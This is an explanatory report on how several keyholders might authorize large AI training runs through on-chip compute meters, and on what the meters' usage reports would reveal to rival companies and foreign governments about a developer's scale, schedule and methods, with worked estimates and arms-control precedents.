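# Keeping metered AI workload data confidential from the keyholders who authorize compute

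## How keyholders would approve large training runs, and what the meter tells them

Multi-party authorization of AI training is a proposed arrangement in which a very large training run needs approval from several independent parties, the keyholders, who give it with cryptographic keys. It is a form of compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development through the specialised chips it depends on. The developer is the company or state body that wants to train a model. Meters, which may be circuits on the chips or software that reads the chips' own counters, count the work done and sign the count. They count in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The developer needs no permission for a run whose total is below a set level, called the gate threshold. Above it, at least m of the n keyholders must sign a licence, which includes a budget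 for the most compute the run may use.

The keyholders could be regulators, auditors, foreign governments or even rival companies. They need some assurance from the meters before and after they sign. But the readings that reassure them can also show how many chips a developer runs, in which months, and on what sort of work, all of which developers guard closely.

### Why several parties would hold the keys

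*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes dividing the "start switch" for a large run among several keyholders. Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would begin processing only once every keyholder had signed the workload. The paper cites as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that opens only when more than one authorized person takes part. The aim is to prevent any actor from using frontier quantities of compute alone.

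*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal, motivated by rivalry between states. Governments hesitate to restrain their own AI programmes without evidence that competitors are doing the same, and no inspectorate exists that all the major powers would trust. The paper therefore proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. A quorum of states could set the processor's rules, and could require several states' approval for any large new training run. A quorum also removes a single point of failure, because a thief who steals a sole authorizer's key can issue unlimited licences (Petrie, 2025, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*).

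Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed a related scheme that would limit everyone's compute at once instead of having keyholders decide on each training run. According to Windows Central, he would put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware so that the world could cut its available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme to stop lone actors also gives every veto-holder great power over technical progress. The number of signatures required, m, determines the balance between these risks. If three of five keyholders must sign, two can refuse or fail to respond without stopping a run, but three who collude can approve anything. Lowering m does little for confidentiality, because all five would normally receive the request even if some of their signatures weren't needed.

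None of this exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, grades twenty mechanisms by feasibility and puts multi-party control in the lowest class, "speculative", noting that "No prototype exists." Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who picks the signatories, or what happens when one of them does not respond. Ansari rates on-chip metering as slightly more feasible, but it still needs research. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track FLOP, but its engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to a similar commercial licence, Intel On Demand, which customers buy to unlock functions on chips they already own. The larger obstacle may be political. *International Security Applications of Flexible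 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes anything of this kind as unlikely unless major governments come to believe that AI is dangerous enough to warrant it.

### Where the gate might sit

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers must report or assess risks, but they don't require keyholders to approve a training run before it starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models above the same threshold to the federal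 government, until the White House revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that both the EU and US rules have relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Proposals to actually gate training runs tend to set higher thresholds. Anthony Aguirre's *Appendixes* to his 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and registration of every run above 10^25 FLOP. It would also require any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second to get regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive telemetry with each request for more computation. About a thousand current AI chips reach that speed at peak, so a great many clusters would be sending telemetry.

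### Counting the compute of a run

The compute of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve; they lose the rest waiting for data or for one another. Take a developer A with 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

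50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

These are realistic values. The H100's peak is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training, and Sastry and colleagues assumed 30% utilization in their cost estimate. At 30%, A's total would fall to about 1.17 × 10^26.

Measured in units of 10^24 FLOP, run A uses about 156 units. The EU threshold is 10 units, a gate at 10^26 FLOP is 100, and Aguirre's limit is 1,000. At a steady pace, run A would reach the 100-unit gate on day 58 of its 90 days.

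A single chip cannot detect that this has happened, because each of A's chips performs only about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the whole run, roughly 1/32,000 of the gate. The gate therefore applies to a sum over many chips, and somebody has to add up the readings, ideally without exposing individual ones.

The metered total of A's cluster also differs from the training compute of A's model. Aguirre's definition of training compute includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a model trained on a larger model's outputs, the larger model's training. It excludes trial models that people look at and discard. A meter records compute without distinguishing among these uses, so a developer that runs many failed experiments could meter far more than 100 units in a year without ever training a model above the gate.

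The meter may count clock cycles instead of FLOP. Petrie (2024) prefers clock cycles in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Every AI chip can track them, and they come close to measuring time in use. But a clock ticks at the same rate whether the arithmetic circuits are busy or idle, so a keyholder who sees only cycles has to assume some utilization, and the safe assumption is 100%. A's run would then read as 389 units instead of 156, and any run at 40% utilization would appear to cross the gate when it had used only 40 units. A cruder meter reveals less about how efficiently a developer trains, but it causes false alarms.

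### One approval, step by step

The design in Petrie's 2024 paper is for "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds an unspent licence. He has mainly a single regulator in mind, though he suggests that several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, might have to sign. Extending his steps to five keyholders, of whom three must sign, and to a budget in FLOP gives a sequence like this one for developer A:

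1. A sends the keyholders a request with the identity numbers of its chips and the budget it wants, say 180 units, which leaves 24 for restarts and wasted stretches. The keyholders might also ask about the owner, the purpose and the location.
2. Each keyholder decides. If three agree, they sign one licence per chip. It holds the chip's number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance. An even split of 180 units over 50,000 chips comes to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP each.
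3. Every chip checks that the licence carries its own number, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signatures match the keyholders' public keys in its firmware.
4. The chip adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and waits for another licence.
5. The meters sign their readings, and some version of those readings reaches the keyholders as a usage report.

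Step 1 already discloses information about the run. Sastry and colleagues observe that vote-holders must know a run's relevant features to judge it, that some of those features are sensitive, and that the scheme's designers would have to choose very carefully what to share. Step 5 can also disclose information, even without a formal report. For example, Petrie worries that chip owners might hoard licences in case approvals stop, so he proposes requiring signed evidence that the old licences are spent before issuing new ones.

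Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles per second would use up in a little under six days, so a 90-day run would need about 16 licences per chip. Short licences let keyholders stop a run quickly, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends finite compute budgets for this reason, as a "controllable pause button". But with licences this short, keyholders would also learn every six days that the chips are still at work. One licence for the whole run would reveal much less about its progress but would be nearly useless in an emergency.

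In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance, so the total allowance in the licences a keyholder has signed is only an upper limit on what the developer has used.

Petrie's later hardware design replaces the serial number with a fresh random number that the chip generates for each request, so nobody can reuse an old licence. It spreads the check over thousands of small circuits per chip, each with its own allowance, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. The design leaves open who decides on approvals. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) addresses that side of the problem with a formal model in which a vote releases a metered compute budget as a signed licence, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise. The paper is about AI agents already in use, but a similar ceiling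 could bind keyholders too.

### Below the gate, or within the budget

A keyholder may want the developer to show either of two facts, and they call for quite different evidence.

One claim is that a workload stayed below the gate and so needed no licence. This is a negative claim about everything the developer's chips did, including work no keyholder has heard of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two ways to support it. The chips may be incapable of a large run, for instance because they sit in small groups whose outside connections are too slow to exchange the updates that joint training requires. Or the operator may account for enough chip-hours as other work that too few remain for a large run. If A's cluster delivers 156 units in 90 days, A must account for at least 56 of them as other work. A cautious keyholder who assumes full utilization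 would want 289 of 389 units accounted for.

The other fact is that an approved run stayed within its budget. Here the keyholders know that the run exists and which chips it uses, so they only need to learn whether its total of 156 units exceeds the limit of 180. Petrie and colleagues expect their guarantee processors to combine detailed records from many chips into a claim such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", with the exact figure withheld. But this total doesn't cover work that A moves to chips outside the licence. If unlisted chips did another 60 units, the run would have used 216 and exceeded its limit, so confirming the budget claim still depends on knowing what A's remaining chips did.

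### The cryptographic terms

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long whatever the file's size. Changing one digit of a meter log changes its hash completely, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A keyholder who stores a log's hash can therefore check later that a log is the original. But hashes hide guessable contents poorly. Given the hash of the number 156, a keyholder could hash every whole number up to 400 and find the match.

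A *commitment* prevents the figure from being guessed. The developer combines the figure with a long random number before hashing and publishes only the hash. The developer also cannot switch to a different figure later, since opening the commitment means revealing both the figure and the random number.

A *Merkle root* is a single hash computed from a whole collection of records, so that changing any record would change the hash. A program hashes the readings of all 50,000 chips, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To show that a reading belongs to the collection, A supplies that reading and about 16 hashes. The other readings stay hidden if each record had its own random number mixed in before hashing.

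A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unaltered. If three of five keyholders must approve, a chip can check three separate signatures, or the keyholders can use a scheme in which any three of them jointly produce one.

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a device or program about itself. In Petrie's 2024 description, the chip collects information such as its firmware version and signs it with its own private key, while the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. Anyone who extracts the private key can sign any reading they like, so the reliability of the evidence depends on how well that key is protected.

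A *zero-knowledge proof* would let A convince a keyholder that the figure inside a commitment is no more than 180 without revealing anything else about it, such as whether it is 156 or 12. But the proof would still verify if a meter had undercounted or A had left a thousand chips out of the total before committing to it, because the proof concerns only the committed figure.

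## What usage reports reveal about scale, schedule and methods

A usage report could be as short as one signed total or as long as a second-by-second record of every chip's power, memory and network traffic. What a keyholder can infer from it depends on which fields it contains and how often it records them. Suppose one of developer A's five keyholders is a rival company, B, which trains similar models on similar chips. B can compare each field with its own runs, so it needs far fewer facts than an outsider would to work out what A is doing.

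### Scale

From the bare total of 156 units, B can get a rough model size with a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model uses two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four.

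One equation can't settle two unknowns, so B also has to guess the ratio of tokens to parameters. An older rule, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, holds that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. With D = 20N, C becomes 120N², and

N = √(1.56 × 10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 1.14 × 10^12

That is about 1.1 trillion parameters and 23 trillion tokens.

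B could check the method on models whose makers published the real figures. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 38 units. From those 38 units alone, the rule gives a reasonable estimate of 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate is about 40% too high and the token estimate nearly 30% too low, because the rule assumes 20 tokens per parameter and Meta used nearly 40. Many developers now go well past 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

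The rule does much worse on DeepSeek-V3, a *sparse* model. Sparse models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion, and only those count towards the FLOP. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 units of compute. From those 3.3 units, the rule estimates 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, neither of which matches the actual model. If A had built a sparse model in DeepSeek's proportions, its 156 units would be consistent with 4.6 trillion parameters and about 100 trillion tokens.

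Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even less certain. In this stage the model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and the tokens come from the model itself. If a third of A's compute went to reinforcement learning, the remaining 104 units would imply 0.93 trillion parameters and 19 trillion tokens. This correction is small because both estimates scale with the square root of compute. But B would probably also like to know how A split its compute, since that shows where A expects gains, and B can't work out the split from a single total.

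Adding network traffic to the reports would tighten the estimate for a sparse model more than adding any other field. FLOP depend on the parameters each token uses, while traffic between chips also depends on the experts a token skips, because a large run trains many copies of the model in parallel and the copies must exchange updates for all their parameters at each step. B would have to allow for compression and for how A splits the model across chips, but FLOP and traffic together would constrain both the total and active parameter counts. Memory use gives a similar but cruder check, because the chips must store every parameter. For reinforcement learning, it would help to add an hourly label separating training from generation.

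If A reports its total compute, chip count and run length, B can work out A's utilization even if the report omits it, because B knows the peak speed of a commercial chip. For example, if A reports 156 units of compute from 50,000 chips over 90 days, B can calculate that those chips could have delivered 389 units at full speed, so A's utilization was 40%. If B's own runs reach only 30%, B learns that A gets a third more training out of the same hardware. A would also struggle to withhold the chip count under a design that issues one licence per chip.

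B can also roughly estimate the cost from the chip count. A's run takes 108 million chip-hours, or about $216 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

### Schedule

The approval request already tells B roughly when A means to start, and daily totals would let it follow the run from there. At 40% utilization, A's cluster does about 1.73 units a day. A healthy run holds that rate steadily, because the chips repeat the same step over and over. Suppose A's run stops for two days partway through and then finishes:

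| Days | Units per day | What B can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 1.73 | The main run has started, at full speed |
| 41–42 | 0 | A failure, or a decision to stop |
| 43–92 | 1.73 | A has resumed with the same set-up |
| 93–130 | 0.3 | The main run is over; A is probably fine-tuning and testing |
| 131 onwards | Rising, with a daily peak | A is serving users, or preparing to |

The way a run restarts may also tell B why it stopped. If usage returns to the old rate at once, B will suspect broken hardware. Several days of low, irregular use before the restart would look more like trouble with the training itself. B can also calculate from the licence budget that, with 180 units approved and 1.73 used each day, A must finish within about 104 days of full-speed running or request more units.

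The end of the main run is the most useful date for a competitor, because release follows after a period of further training and testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Gaps vary, and many are now shorter, but B could roughly estimate A's usual gap from one or two of A's earlier releases. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, expects companies to be wary of publishing start and end dates because competitors could move their own releases to come out first.

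Monthly reports would still reveal some of what daily reports do. A full 30-day month at A's steady rate comes to 51.8 units, and the month with the outage comes to 48.4, a shortfall of two days' work. B could no longer tell which two days were lost, or rule out a slight slowdown over the whole month, but it would know that something had gone wrong. It could also still estimate when the run ended, to within a few days, from the shortfall in the last month.

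### Methods

A meter that counts operations by number format would directly reveal a choice of technique. Recent AI chips run arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, but the coarser rounding can destabilize training. If most of A's 156 units were in 8-bit arithmetic, B would learn that the approach works at this scale without running the experiment itself. Formats also affect what B could learn from electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 showing that power alone only loosely constrains the number of operations, partly because the energy per operation depends on the format.

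Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Most researchers who have measured this want to help inspectors catch hidden training, but their results apply equally when an honest developer's readings reach a rival.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and fitted a classifier to the readings. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and did almost as well from five seconds of data as from thirty. The readings keep the contents of a workload private, and the paper calls them privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to a model's weights, data or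 code. However, a log of which chips were training and when would still give B the hourly label it needs to separate A's reinforcement learning into its parts.

An outside sensor can do the same job without any software on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier told training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, though it had not seen the test models before. It could recognize training mainly because power draw dips at the end of each step, when the chip updates the parameters.

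A keyholder would not need examples of the work it wanted to detect. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current while it idled and served a small model, and built a detector from those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the detector also flagged every window of prompt processing, although this is ordinary work. B could use the same method to detect that A had changed its operations, without knowing what the change was.

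These last two experiments used one chip, and their probes took thousands or millions of samples a second. Daily energy totals would lose nearly all of that detail, but even a coarse power record can reveal something about the workload. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning*, cite a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% headroom below the equipment's maximum power, because all the chips peak together. Inference left about 21%. So a report that gave only peak power would hint at whether training or inference dominated.

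A meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre falls between these cases. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a facility in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their model, power rises while the chips compute and dips while they exchange results, about once a second. An algorithm that tracked this cycle detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. Training may be harder to detect in real facilities than in this simulation.

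The tempo also depends on the size of the model, the amount of data per step and how the developer spreads the work over the chips, so B could combine it with other fields to infer settings that A never reported. A's cluster performs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If B saw one step per second and trusted its guess of 1.14 trillion parameters, it could calculate that A uses about 2.9 million tokens per step. A wrong guess about the model's size would make this figure wrong too, but B might have network or memory data to correct the guess.

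The most detailed evidence about methods comes from network traffic, and from a system in everyday use. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, wanted to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers do not tell the operator how they have set up their runs. The network switches recorded when each flow of data began, where it came from and went, how large it was and how long it lasted. From this the system works in three stages:

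1. It groups chips that exchange data, since chips in different jobs have no reason to talk to each other. One minute of records from 2,880 chips yielded 19 separate training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the customers.
2. It works out how each job divides its labour. Chips that hold successive layers of one model pass each other small messages of constant size, while chips that hold copies of the same layers exchange large bursts of varying size at the end of each step. On five jobs of 1,024 chips each, the system labelled every link correctly from a single minute of data.
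3. It uses the bursts to mark where each step ends, and rebuilds a timeline for each chip. Compared with the logs of a 1,024-chip test job, the timing was off by less than 0.3%.

A keyholder with records like these would know how many runs A had going, how many machines each used, and how A had arranged them. This is fairly realistic, because verification proposals include devices that would collect such records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list six ways to check compliance with a treaty, including power sensors and network taps, which intercept data passing between chips. They want the analysis of data from these devices to be confidential. A daily count of bytes would not show the links between particular chips that LLMPrism depends on, but it could still help B estimate the size of the model.

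Evidence that readings can expose a model's internal structure is more limited. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) collected power and temperature readings about seven times a second while a data-centre chip ran language and vision models. Their classifier named the model's family correctly more than 89% of the time on average, and identified the number of layers and attention heads (parallel units inside each layer) in every case. But it chose from a short list of known designs, most of the models were tiny by current standards, and each ran on a single chip. B could not use this method to work out a new design spread over 50,000 chips. Nvidia responded to the finding by advising customers with security-sensitive work to disable these readings, which are the same kind that a usage report might use.

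### What developers withhold, and why

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 marked a change in what leading developers publish. OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Less than three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's parameter count, token count and compute.

How much developers disclose now depends roughly on whether they release their models or sell access to them. Developers who release their models for anyone to download can't hide the architecture, and some publish much more. Meta and DeepSeek, for example, gave token counts and chip-hours for the models discussed above. Developers who sell access to closed models tend to describe safety tests at length but say very little about the training run. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 has no parameter count or compute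 figure. Regulators get more than the public, since the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation on general-purpose models. Companies also keep details from their suppliers. Jiang and colleagues could not obtain the configurations of outside customers' jobs on their own platform, so they had to test LLMPrism on internal jobs.

Belfield lists what a company might share before a large run and gives the likely objection to sharing each item. Expected FLOP would help competitors judge a model's performance and its maker's costs. A cluster's location and power would also indicate costs, and might invite cyberattacks. He still thinks governments and the public would benefit from knowing these details, so he wants the drawbacks and benefits weighed in each case instead of everything being kept secret.

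However, secrecy is weak evidence of commercial value. A company may withhold a figure simply because publishing it brings no benefit. Other motives are less respectable. Belfield, for example, mentions the allegation that developers hide their datasets because openness would help copyright holders sue them. Meta and DeepSeek published many of these details while competing at or near the frontier, which suggests that companies can disclose them after the fact and remain competitive.

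The case for secrecy is stronger for information about a run still in progress. Meta and DeepSeek published when their models were finished, too late for a rival to respond before the release. A usage report would reach B while B still had time to bring forward a launch, hire away staff or order more chips. Utilization and number formats stay useful for longer, because B can learn from them what it could achieve on its own hardware. For a sparse model, the parameter count is probably the least valuable item because the estimate is so loose.

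### How much outsiders can already see

A usage report does the developer little harm if rivals and foreign governments already know most of what it reveals, and they can already learn a good deal about buildings and chips. Belfield points out that satellite data can often show a site's energy source, such as gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. He also argues that the largest clusters, at around a gigawatt, make economic sense only for frontier training, so it will become increasingly obvious where such runs take place. Research groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates of the compute behind closed models.

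Outsiders mostly see capacity this way. A's 50,000 chips would draw around 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and networking, and an analyst who identified the site could get the chip count roughly right. Over 90 days, those chips could have done anything from almost nothing to 389 units of work, on one large run or a thousand small ones. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They also list as an open problem how to estimate the best utilization a given workload could reach on a given cluster, even when the inspector knows both. A signed reading of 156 units would give B a single figure to plan around instead of the analyst's range.

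Cloud companies know much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that they already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware, which is probably enough to tell whether a workload is large-scale training and how much compute it used. LLMPrism supports this and shows that they can infer even more. But a cloud company sees only its own customers' work, under a contract, and its business depends on their trust. A keyholder might be a direct competitor or a hostile state, and would receive reports from every developer in the scheme. Some leading developers also run their own data centres, so no outside company holds their data.

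Other techniques extract information about the model itself. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the APIs through which companies sell access to language models do not fully hide the models' architecture. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes inferring the architecture of neural networks from a GPU's electromagnetic leakage several metres away. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports accuracy of up to 97.6% for layer structure. Architecture may therefore be less secret than developers would like. But B can query a model only once A offers access to it, and someone has to be near the machine to use an antenna. Neither method would let B follow A's training day by day from B's own office.

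Competition law is another reason to treat keyholders differently from other audiences. Belfield notes that companies can publish sensitive commercial information, or give it to governments, without raising antitrust concerns, but sharing it privately among a select group of competitors may raise them. A panel of keyholders that includes B would be such a group. Belfield suggests sharing only what is necessary, or passing the information through a third party or a government process.

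## What keyholders need to know, and the case for telling them less

A usage report can harm developer A even if no keyholder intends to misuse it. B's engineers might read it out of curiosity, a government might demand a copy, or an intruder might steal one. A contract that restrains B would not stop the intruder, so the right protection depends on which of these A is trying to guard against.

### Confidential from whom

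The mildest case is a keyholder that follows the rules but studies everything it receives. Cryptographers call such a party "honest but curious". B would be one if it voted fairly on A's requests but also passed A's reports to its own engineers. A contract could forbid this, but A would struggle to prove a breach. If B moved to 8-bit arithmetic a month after reading that A had done so, B could claim that it had already planned to.

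Keyholders may also pool what they see. Suppose A gives one keyholder the total of 156 units, and another the chip count and the length of the run. Neither can work out A's utilization alone, but together they easily can. To be safe, A has to judge how much its reports reveal as if one party received all of them.

A keyholder can also lose control of the data against its will. Its government could order it to hand over its files and forbid it to tell A. A hacker could copy the files without the keyholder finding out. Contracts and good intentions would help little in either case. Prompt deletion would protect old reports but not new ones, so the only dependable protection is for the keyholder never to hold the data.

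A foreign government would look for different things in the same report. B mostly wants to know how A trains so efficiently and when it will release its model. A foreign government may not care about number formats, unless it passes them to companies at home, but it would care a great deal about where A's chips are, how many chips A's country has in total, and whether that country is pulling ahead. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect armed forces that rely on AI chips to resist any scheme that lets outsiders locate all of those chips. They also warn that an apparent shift in military power could tempt other states into a preventive war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* likewise says the difficulty is most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity reveal other strategic secrets. Rounding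 A's monthly totals might therefore hide an outage from B while still revealing most of what a foreign government wanted to know.

### More keyholders, more copies

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) says that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees of the kind described earlier would give "genuinely multilateral control" over frontier AI. Sharing control prevents misuse of the keys better than it protects the data, because a wrongful approval requires m dishonest keyholders, but any one keyholder can leak the data.

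If each keyholder has an independent chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n keyholders is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for a scheme that doesn't exist, but 5% will do as an illustration. For comparison, suppose each keyholder also has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt enough to sign anything:

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt keyholders can approve a run | Chance of at least one leak |
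|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 30% |

Going from three keyholders to seven makes a wrongful approval far less likely but roughly doubles the chance of a leak. If each keyholder's 5% chance of leaking is annual, the chance of a leak over five years is 54% with three keyholders and 83% with seven.

The table assumes that keyholders fail independently. If they tend to fail together, it overstates the risk of a leak and understates the risk of corruption. Keyholders who all used the same software, for example, might all fall to the same attack. If they always failed together, both columns would read 5% whatever the number of keyholders. The multi-party rule would then add no protection against corruption, so a designer should not seek that kind of correlation just to reduce leaks.

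The calculation also counts leaks without considering how much each one reveals. A loses almost nothing if a stolen file contains only the statement that A stayed within its budget, but a file of daily totals gives the thief the whole schedule. A can't do much about the number of keyholders, but the scheme's designers can decide how much information each keyholder receives.

### The transparency-security trade-off

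Arms-control negotiators have faced a similar problem since at least the 1920s. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals don't simply agree to stop arms races, given how expensive they are. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain it, since a state could prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. The paper argues that inspectors would also see things that help an enemy. Any deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned.

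They express this in a model with one state that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period, the arming state can secretly spend k on new weapons, which succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for later periods, the state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of conflict. The monitoring state can use this surplus to reward compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than if the other side caught and punished it. The bracket on the left is the chance that the cheater loses its reward, either because the weapons work and everyone sees them, or because the attempt fails and monitoring uncovers it.

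If λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 12 and k is 0.2, the deal needs a τ of at least 0.44, meaning that monitoring must catch at least 44% of failed attempts. If G rises to 20, the minimum rises to 89%. This minimum sets a lower limit on openness, which rises with the temptation to cheat. The upper limit is the point at which the monitoring state would rather use what it has seen to attack or arm itself than keep the deal. When the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no deal can work. If monitoring exposed nothing useful in a conflict, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the two sides could always find a deal, even without perfect detection.

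Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme example of this problem. By 1996, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but a visit would also have revealed how he protected himself. He had good reason to fear this, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

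Disclosing a secret can be embarrassing as well as dangerous. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed how little it had in store, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A developer with thousands of idle chips might likewise object to meters because they would reveal how much of its hardware sits unused.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for limiting what inspectors see. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Negotiators settled on narrower access. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides accepted the risk that some violations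 might go undetected.

These cases fit the theory well, but earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal before it is useful to work on how to share proof without helping spies. A perfect meter would not persuade a government that had no wish to limit its AI programme. Civilian uses make limits harder still. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that nearly all technology has some, and that states don't want to limit the valuable ones. AI chips plainly have valuable civilian uses.

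Harack and colleagues apply the trade-off to AI and say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond compliance, and how much the other side's spies already know. A check that revealed nothing beyond compliance might avoid the trade-off. They focus on states but see a similar problem for companies, and they reason that a method good enough to reassure an intelligence agency would usually protect trade secrets too. They also advise governments to keep AI clusters away from other sensitive equipment, which would reduce what inspectors could see by accident.

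Both works deal mostly with a single verifier. If the model is extended to five keyholders, three of whom must sign, the lower limit depends on the three who are easiest to convince. The upper limit depends on the most dangerous of all five, because all five get the report. Adding a keyholder can lower the upper limit but never raise it, as long as everyone receives the same data.

### The need-to-know argument

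The case for telling keyholders less can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. The decision to approve a run depends on only a few facts.
2. Finer data mainly helps the developer's rivals.
3. Someone can check the few facts without giving keyholders the finer data.
4. Keyholders should therefore receive only the few facts.

Belfield's list of what a company could disclose before training suggests that a good decision requires a lot of information. The list includes the model's expected capabilities and risks, whether its data contain biological sequences, how the company will watch for surprises during training, and how many weeks outside testers will have. He also wants officials to compare the items with one another. Training time, compute, dataset size and predicted capability should be in proportion, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. A keyholder who sees one bit,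 "within budget" or "over budget", cannot make these comparisons. After a few years of seeing only "within budget", a keyholder may sign without thinking, and five keyholders who do so provide no more safety than one.

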